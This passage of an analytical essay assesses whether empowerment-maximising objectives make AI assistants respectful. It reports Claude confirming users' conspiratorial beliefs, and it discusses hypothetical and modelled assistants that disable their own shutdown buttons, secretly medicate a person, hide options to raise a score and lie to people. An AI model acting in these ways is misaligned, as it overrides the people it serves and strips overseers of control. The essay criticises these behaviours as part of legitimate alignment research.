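These figures describe the potential for harm, not confirmed harm, because a conversation seldom shows what someone's values are or what she did afterwards. Sharma and colleagues compare this to a doctor's power over a patient, which creates the potential for harm even when the doctor uses it well.

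They also looked for signs that a distortion had actually occurred, such as users regretting a message the AI had written. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations (about 1 in 2,100) and of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent (about 1 in 5,600). The true rates may be higher, because someone who regrets a message may not return to tell the chatbot.

The ratings are approximate. The researchers report that more than 95 per cent of Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's. But the scale has only four levels, so a model that answered "mild" every time would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". Severe cases are also so rare that a few false alarms in every thousand conversations could outnumber the real ones.

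The risk was concentrated in personal matters. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some distortion, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software development. In the most worrying cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that people were conspiring against them, or wrote romantic messages word for word for users who kept returning for the next one. Users mostly asked for these things, and Anthropic stresses that they handed over their judgement voluntarily, without Claude pushing them to.

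#### Why approval is a poor guide

Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a larger share of thumbs up than average.

Users gave lower approval than average when they showed signs of having acted against their values or adopted judgements that were not their own. But users who seemed to have taken on false beliefs gave higher approval than average, presumably because they thought the beliefs were true. A company relying on ratings would therefore hear complaints about the message Ana regretted, but not about a mistaken belief that her daughter was plotting against her.

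The comparison has its own weaknesses. People who leave ratings are not typical users, and they rate the whole conversation, so a thumbs up may be for a useful reply near the start. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more cautious answer. The proportion of conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, but the researchers could not tell whether Claude, its users or the kind of people who leave ratings had changed.

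Ratings matter because companies use human preferences to train preference models, which score an assistant's responses during its training. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 invented conversations designed to lead an assistant to take over someone's judgement. Selecting the responses it scored highest changed the share that did so only a little. Training this preference model to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses was not enough to make it discourage them from taking over a person's judgement.

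In 2025 Benjamin Sturgeon and colleagues released HumanAgencyBench, which tests whether an assistant asks clarifying questions, avoids manipulating the user's values, corrects misinformation, leaves important decisions to the user, encourages learning and keeps social boundaries. The assistants they tested gave low to moderate support for users' agency. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding manipulation of values, so an average score can hide the weakness that matters most to a particular user.

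Language models wrote the test questions and marked the answers, so the benchmark is easy to repeat with each new model. It measures what an assistant does in a single reply. A reply that encourages a user to write her own letter to the bank would score well for encouraging learning, even if she had written such letters for forty years and only wanted this one finished quickly.

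## Does maximising empowerment produce respectful help?

Ana's approval is a poor guide to how well a chatbot treats her, because people often approve of an assistant that confirms their mistakes. Empowerment does not depend on what she approves of, so it might be a better target. The argument for it has three steps:

1. Respectful help leaves people able to pursue whatever they choose.
2. Empowerment measures that ability.
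3. So an assistant that maximises someone's empowerment helps them respectfully.

No researcher has put the argument in quite this form, and few would make empowerment an assistant's only aim. Du and colleagues added it to other rewards. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) describes Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani's proposed replacement for Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which combined three rules about empowerment. Only one of them was to keep the person's own empowerment high. But empowerment affects an assistant's behaviour even when it is only one part of the objective, so it still matters where the argument fails.

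### Respect and ability can come apart

A second stroke would take away many of Ana's abilities, so hiding the tablets in her porridge may leave her better able to pursue whatever she chooses than an honest conversation would. A surgeon who respects Bob's refusal of a feeding tube may leave him unable to pursue anything.

Heitzig and Potham's objective would weigh Ana's refusal against her later abilities. For one person at one later moment, with the settings for caution and fairness at 1, their long-term score is

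score = −log₂ [the average of 2^(−power)]

The average covers all possible futures. Because 2^(−power) is large when power is small, even a modest chance of losing most of one's power lowers the score a lot.

They don't discuss secret medicine, but we can put it into the formula. Suppose Ana has 10 bits of power over her daily life and 1 more bit because she decides whether to take the tablets. A stroke would cost her 4 bits. She will refuse the tablets, which leaves her with a 20 per cent risk of a stroke, and her score is

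−log₂ (0.8 × 2⁻¹¹ + 0.2 × 2⁻⁷) = 9 bits

Drugging her secretly takes away the 1 bit. If the tablets cut her risk to 10 per cent, her score falls to 8.7 bits, so the assistant would respect her refusal. If they cut it to 2 per cent, her score rises to 9.6 bits, so the assistant would drug her. It would do so whenever the tablets cut her risk below about 7 per cent.

An assistant like this gives Ana's refusal a weight of 1 bit. In Groll's terms, the refusal is one consideration among others and never settles the matter. Heitzig and Potham expect something similar with dangerous objects, though they offer no formal analysis. Their assistant would give someone the means to harm themselves only if it predicted that the person most probably would not do so, which may be sensible but is also paternalistic.

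### What the measures get right

If a carer always picks Ana's clothes without asking, she has 0 bits of empowerment on all the measures, and most people would say he isn't treating her well. The measures also mostly fit the experiments on learned helplessness. A dog that can end a shock by pressing a panel has 1 bit of influence over the shock, and a dog whose panel does nothing has 0 bits.

Effective empowerment accounts for the dogs less well. A dog that has mastered the panel presses it every time, and because its behaviour is predictable, it also scores 0, even though control over the shock protected it from helplessness.

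An outcome that people can't influence scores 0 for empowerment, whether or not they welcome it. Schulz's care-home residents had no influence over their surprise visits, so an assistant that maximised empowerment would have no reason to prefer those visits to inescapable shocks, unless the visits or the shocks changed what people could do later.

Ana might also tell her carer, "You choose, I trust your taste." She has given up no autonomy in Deci and Ryan's sense, but her empowerment calculated one step ahead is still 0 bits. It is above zero over a longer horizon if she can take the decision back whenever she likes. So the time horizon has to be long enough to distinguish a carer who has permission from one who doesn't.

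### Pressure and habit

Suppose Ana can have any of four shirts, but her helper sighs whenever she asks for one that isn't blue. Her channel capacity is still 2 bits, because she can get any of the four by asking. Sighing can even raise her channel capacity. If a carer picked all her clothes but sighed when she complained, she could influence whether he sighed, which is worth up to 1 bit.

Effective empowerment responds to pressure, falling to 0 if Ana gives in and always takes blue. But it also falls to 0 if nobody sighs and she always takes blue because she likes it, since her behaviour is the same in both cases.

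An assistant that maximised this quantity could raise the score of the Ana who likes blue by hiding her blue shirt. She would then have to choose among the other three, and if she wore each of them equally often, her score would rise from 0 to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Myers and colleagues do not propose this, but nothing in the formula rules it out.

The method Ellis and colleagues used for coding assistants leads to the opposite mistake. It treats a predictable choice as one the assistant may as well make, and they suggest extending it to agents that automatically take any action a person would predictably take. Such an assistant would put the blue shirt on Ana without asking. She would need several minutes and a good deal of strength to take it off, whereas a programmer can reject a line of code with one keystroke.

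In principle, Heitzig and Potham's measure can distinguish the two versions of Ana, because it depends on what she would do under each possible goal. If she takes blue because she likes it, she would ask for green on a day when she wanted green, and her individual power is 2 bits. If she always gives in to the sigh, she would take blue even when she wanted green, and her power is 0.

Pressure can also win only some of the time. Heitzig and Potham sketch a model in which people act out of habit or social custom with some probability, and otherwise choose more or less sensibly. If guilt decides for Ana on half of her mornings, she gets blue whenever she wants it and each other shirt half the time. Her individual power is then

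log₂ (1² + 3 × 0.5²) = 0.81 bits

The model is hard to fill in. If Ana has worn blue every day since March, nobody has seen what she does when she wants green, so an assistant can't learn from her behaviour whether she is happy with blue or feels pressured into it. It could ask her, but she might call the sighing helper wonderful, and guilt that lasts long enough can change what she wants.

### Help that leaves people less able

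Ana's empowerment score is the same whether she dresses herself or a helper dresses her in whichever shirt she asks for. That seems right as far as respect goes, because she can rely on someone willingly. But after two months of help, she may no longer be able to dress without him. Liu and colleagues, who took an AI assistant away from people solving fractions, describe this as a conflict of objectives, in which a system built to be helpful immediately may undermine what people can do in the long run.

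Whether a score reflects this loss depends on how the model describes Ana. Modellers usually give a person a policy, a rule for how likely each action is in each situation. Suppose the model records only whether she is dressed and whether her helper is there, and under the policy she gets the shirt she wants on 80 per cent of mornings when she is alone. The model will predict 80 per cent after one morning of help and after two hundred. An assistant planning with this model would find that dressing her does her no later harm.

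The same model can't represent learned dependence, because it gives Ana a fixed rule. Her rule changes when she starts holding out her arms because it gets her some conversation.

Heitzig and Potham's framework allows for a solution. In their model, people respond to the assistant's past actions only through the current state of the world, so designers could add Ana's recent practice to the state and measure how her success depends on it. None of the paper's small worked examples does this.

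Even an assistant that accounted for people's skills fading would have little reason to preserve them if it expected always to be available. Heitzig and Potham therefore propose making it plan as though, at each step, there were some chance that it would stop working, for a while or for good. They require this chance to be higher than the rate at which the assistant discounts the future, so above 1 per cent a step if γ is 0.99. In a harsher variant, the assistant assumes that it might become corrupted and start working to reduce people's power.

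We can illustrate this by comparing an assistant that always dresses Ana with one that coaches her to dress herself. The percentages are invented. Staying in her nightclothes counts as a fifth goal, which she can always reach.

| After two months of | She gets the shirt she wants if the assistant works | She gets it if the assistant has broken down | Individual power if it works | Individual power if it has broken down |
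|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being dressed | 100% | 20% | 2.32 bits | 0.21 bits |
| Being coached | 90% | 80% | 2.08 bits | 1.83 bits |

An assistant that expected never to break down would dress her, because dressing her scores 2.32 bits and coaching her scores 2.08. If it assumed a 10 per cent chance of breaking down, it would coach her, because the long-term score would be 2.06 bits for coaching and 1.91 for dressing. The two scores are equal when the assumed chance is about 6 per cent.

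A good machine probably fails on far fewer than 6 per cent of mornings. Designers might therefore have to make the assistant greatly overestimate its own failure rate, and the rate they chose would decide how much practice Ana got. If they set it too high, the assistant would coach her through buttons she had decided to give up, like the friend who refuses to help with the bookcase for the other person's own good. The correction also doesn't account for why people depend on help. If Ana holds out her arms because she wants company, she needs that more than coaching.

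### Options that people give up on purpose

Most commitments reduce people's options, so an assistant that maximises empowerment may obstruct them. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues call this perhaps the main risk of their own method. They point out that a family that decides to have a child can travel to far fewer places on holiday, but nobody wants an assistant that gets in the way of having children.

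The problem also arises with smaller decisions. If Ana gives three of her four shirts to her granddaughter, her channel capacity over what she wears drops from 2 bits to 0. Her helper should take the shirts to the post office, but an assistant that maximised her empowerment would do better not to send them.

Odysseus is a harder case. Once his men have tied him to the mast, he has almost no influence over the next hour, so an assistant with a short horizon would leave him untied. One that looked further ahead would tie him up, because he would lose everything if he swam to the Sirens. But tying him up was respectful because he had ordered it, and this assistant would do it even if he hadn't.

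The difficulty with having children gets worse when an assistant counts everybody's power. Heitzig and Potham's total for a group is

group power = −log₂ [the sum of 2^(−power) over all its members]

Two parents with 4 bits each have a group power of 3 bits. Suppose they have a baby with 1 bit and lose nothing themselves. The sum rises from 0.125 to 0.625, and the group's power falls to 0.68 bits. Every additional person lowers the group's power under this formula, however much power that person has, because each person adds a positive amount to the sum. An assistant guided by the formula would therefore count a birth as a loss. This problem already arises in a family of three, although Heitzig and Potham expect questions about population to arise in very large settings.

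Counting options also makes trivial ones look important. If Ana's carer buys more towels so that she can choose among 16 colours instead of 4, her influence grows by 2 bits, while letting her decide whether to have a bath at all adds only 1. Heitzig and Potham recognise part of the problem. They say that a list of possible goals can distort the measure because some goals come in many more versions than others, and that whoever writes the list could exploit this. They suggest counting every possible state of the world as a goal to avoid needing a list, but 16 towels would still make 16 different states.

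### What an assistant might do to raise the score

Even if a measure counted the right things, an assistant could raise the score by disrespectful means. The four conditions for respectful help mostly concern how help is given, such as whether the helper influences people only through reasons they could inspect and whether those people can end the help.

Heitzig and Potham's assistant does well on some of this. It asks Ana to confirm an instruction that might be a mistake, and then it obeys. It also has a reason to tell her in advance how it will respond, because people reach their goals more easily when they know what a machine will do. Their 2025 version gives the example of a robot that labels its buttons truthfully when it could have left them blank. An assistant that maximised channel capacity would have no reason to label them, because the calculation leaves out what Ana believes.

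An assistant can also control people by shaping their beliefs. Heitzig and Potham hypothesise that their assistant might lead people to believe false things about each other when the truth would make them worse at reaching their goals, but they haven't demonstrated this.

For example, Ana and a neighbour would both enjoy a weekly lunch at the community hall, but each will go only if the other does. An assistant could tell each of them that the other has already promised to come. Both would go and have a better week, but they would have acted on a lie. Heitzig and Potham suggest subtracting a penalty for the gap between what people believe about others' behaviour and what the assistant predicts. That would discourage this lie, but not a lie to Ana that the bakery has closed, because the penalty covers only beliefs about other people's behaviour.

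#### Pausing it and getting rid of it

Ana can also refuse help by switching the assistant off. In a simple model, Heitzig and Potham give a person two buttons, one that pauses the assistant until the person restarts it and one that destroys it, and let the assistant decide which buttons work. They prove that for most settings it will disable the destroy button, because pressing it would permanently end the assistant's help. It leaves the pause button working unless it expects the person to press it too often, or its help adds too much to the person's power.

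In their numerical example, someone has 90 bits of power without the assistant and 100 with it. The assistant lets them pause it only if it expects them to do so less than about 1 time in 11.

The threshold may really be much stricter. The proof scores a situation in which someone has I bits as −1/I, but the paper's general formula makes it −1/2^I. If we put the general formula into the same model, the assistant leaves the pause button working only if

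chance of pausing < 1 ÷ [γ × (2^d − 1)]

where d is the number of bits its help adds. With γ at 0.99, the limit is 34 per cent for 2 extra bits, 14 per cent for 3, and 0.1 per cent for the 10 extra bits in their example. On either version, the assistant becomes harder to switch off as it becomes more useful, and the people most likely to lose the button are those most likely to press it.

Heitzig and Potham aren't sure that this is undesirable, since the assistant blocks the buttons only when doing so increases people's power. That defence works only if power is all that matters. A woman who has agreed to have a carer is entitled to dismiss him, even if he is excellent and she will miss him. If he changed the locks so that she couldn't do without him, he would be wronging her, however much he improved her abilities.

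### People the assistant isn't helping

Respecting Ana doesn't justify disregarding her daughter. An assistant that maximised only Ana's empowerment would rate a daughter who came whenever Ana called above one who had a life of her own.

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested how often help for one person reduces another's influence. They generated 400 five-by-five grids with walls and movable boxes. In each grid, an assistant helped a simulated user while a simulated bystander pursued its own goals. Some assistants maximised the user's effective empowerment, and others inferred the user's goal and helped with that. The researchers compared the bystander's effective empowerment with its level when the assistant acted at random.

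The table shows how often the bystander ended up with less influence. Each row covers 100 grids.

| What the assistant could do | It maximised the user's empowerment | It inferred the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes beside it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes beside it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The range from 27 to 96 per cent covers both methods, and the 96 per cent came from goal inference. The highest figure for assistants that maximised empowerment was 56 per cent. The difference between the methods was reliable only in the last two rows.

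Yang and colleagues also observed how the losses occurred. In one grid, the bystander began in a corner behind a box. The user's goals never appeared in that corner, so the assistant gained nothing by moving the box, and the bystander stayed there. In another, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them stopped on the bystander's goal and stayed there. Assistants that inferred goals froze the bystander whenever it came near the user, apparently treating it as interference. Assistants that maximised empowerment did this less, perhaps because their calculation already assumed that the bystander would move at random.

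These figures show that the problem is common in such grids, but not how serious it is. Their definition counts any drop in influence, however small, and an assistant with no consistent effect on bystanders would still lower the bystanders' influence in some grids by chance. The simulated people also never changed their behaviour, whereas a real daughter who found a robot parked in the hallway every morning would complain or move it.

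One remedy is to maximise the two people's empowerment together. Yang and colleagues tried this in more grids, including 106 where the ordinary assistant had reduced the bystander's influence. The joint objective raised that influence in 52 per cent of the 106 and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. The objective also weighted the two people equally, and no formula can settle whether Ana's assistant owes her neighbour as much as it owes her.

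### Three replies

Defenders of empowerment could reply that most of these failures come from crude versions of the idea. One answer is to give the assistant a better model of people. In Heitzig and Potham's sketch, how well someone decides can depend on the situation, so the assistant gains by putting them in situations where they decide well. It might discuss rehabilitation with Ana in the morning rather than after physiotherapy. If the model includes how people learn, the assistant also has a reason to teach them.

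This would repair several of the cases above, including the fading skill. But the assistant's help would then depend on the model being right, and Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce one that is convenient but wrong, a form of wishful thinking. They also note that an assistant's predictions can change what they predict. If the assistant predicts that Ana will fail with the sleeve, it steps in and never finds out whether she would have succeeded, like a parent who starts with a low opinion of a child's skill.

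Another answer is to **weight goals by evidence**. Heitzig and Potham suggest that an assistant could start out ignorant of what people want and update its beliefs as it watches them. It would then average over the goals, weighting each by its probability, whereas the original measure weights them all equally.

This helps with the couple who want a child. Suppose the evidence puts 90 per cent of the weight on futures with a child and 10 per cent on futures without one. If the assistant helps them have a child, they can reach every future with a child but none without, so the weighted sum is 0.9, compared with 0.1 if it obstructs them. An assistant maximising this sum would help, even though the couple could reach many more futures without a child.

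But this brings back the guessing that empowerment was meant to avoid. Behaviour caused by pressure can also look like evidence of desire. After months of being sighed at, for example, everything Ana has done suggests that she wants the blue shirt.

The third possibility is to use empowerment **as a limit on what the assistant may do**, and let some other aim, such as doing what Ana asks, guide it within that limit. In one version, by Heitzig and Potham, an action is permissible only if people's expected long-term power stays at least as high as it would be if today's level continued. An assistant under this rule has no reason to buy more towels or hide the blue shirt, and it brings Ana the shirt if she asks for it.

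This is the most promising of the three, but the limit still blocks willing sacrifices. An assistant that could never lower anyone's power couldn't help a couple have a child or help Ana give away her shirts. Heitzig and Potham mention that such a rule might be impossible to satisfy. Ageing seems a likely case, since even the best care may not keep a ninety-year-old's power from falling. Designers could let people waive the limit for themselves, provided they understood what they were giving up. But then the waiver would protect Ana's authority, and the assistant would use the measure of power only to decide when to ask for one.

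### Maximising the feeling of freedom instead

A psychologist might object that empowerment is the wrong thing to measure. In the studies of Belgian and Chinese teenagers, how willingly students relied on their parents predicted their well-being better than whether they decided alone. So perhaps an assistant should maximise how freely people feel they are acting. It would then notice the sigh, and would have no reason to discourage people from having children or wearing blue every day.

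But people can feel free when they aren't. Suppose Ana's wardrobe has four buttons, and all of them bring the blue shirt. She may enjoy pressing a different button each morning and think the machine chooses well. She could feel very free while having 0 bits of influence over her clothes.

An assistant that learned from Ana's ratings might find such tricks without anyone intending it to. Since even trivial choices can motivate people, the easiest way to make her feel free may be to let her choose the towel and decide everything else for her. The secret tablets wouldn't lower her ratings either.

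An assistant rewarded for willingness could also try to change Ana's values. It would gain by persuading her that she had always wanted to get up at seven, the time when the care agency has a helper free. Sharma and colleagues argue that empowering people means treating their values as something they must discover for themselves, rather than building "good" values into the assistant in advance.

No one has trained an assistant on felt autonomy and tested it for this, so the objection is based on what the target would reward. Designers still have reason to consider how people feel, because asking Ana whether she feels pressured would reveal the sigh, which channel capacity doesn't measure. Measuring her influence as well would reveal the problem with the four buttons, which her answers wouldn't show. But an assistant that had to do well on both measures could still put tablets in her porridge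 if they worked well enough, because she would feel no different and the 1 bit she lost would be small compared with the abilities she kept.

The final table compares the cases, assuming that Ana starts with four shirts, wears each equally often unless otherwise stated, and makes no mistakes. The bits refer to the decision in question, and the last two columns are judgements, not calculations.

| Case | Channel capacity | Effective empowerment | Individual power | Does she feel free? | Is it respectful? |
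|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She picks a shirt and puts it on herself | 2 | 2 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Her helper puts on whichever shirt she asks for | 2 | 2 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Her carer always picks, without asking | 0 | 0 | 0 | Probably not | No |
| He pulls her sore arm through the sleeve whatever she says | 0 | 0 | 0 | No | No |
| She always takes blue because she likes it | 2 | 0 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
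| She always takes blue because her helper sighs at the others | 2 | 0 | 0, if the model includes the guilt; otherwise 2 | No | No |
| Four buttons all bring the blue shirt | 0 | 0 | 0 | Until she finds out | No |
| She gives three shirts away and her helper posts them | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Her daughter hides tablets in her porridge | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes | No |
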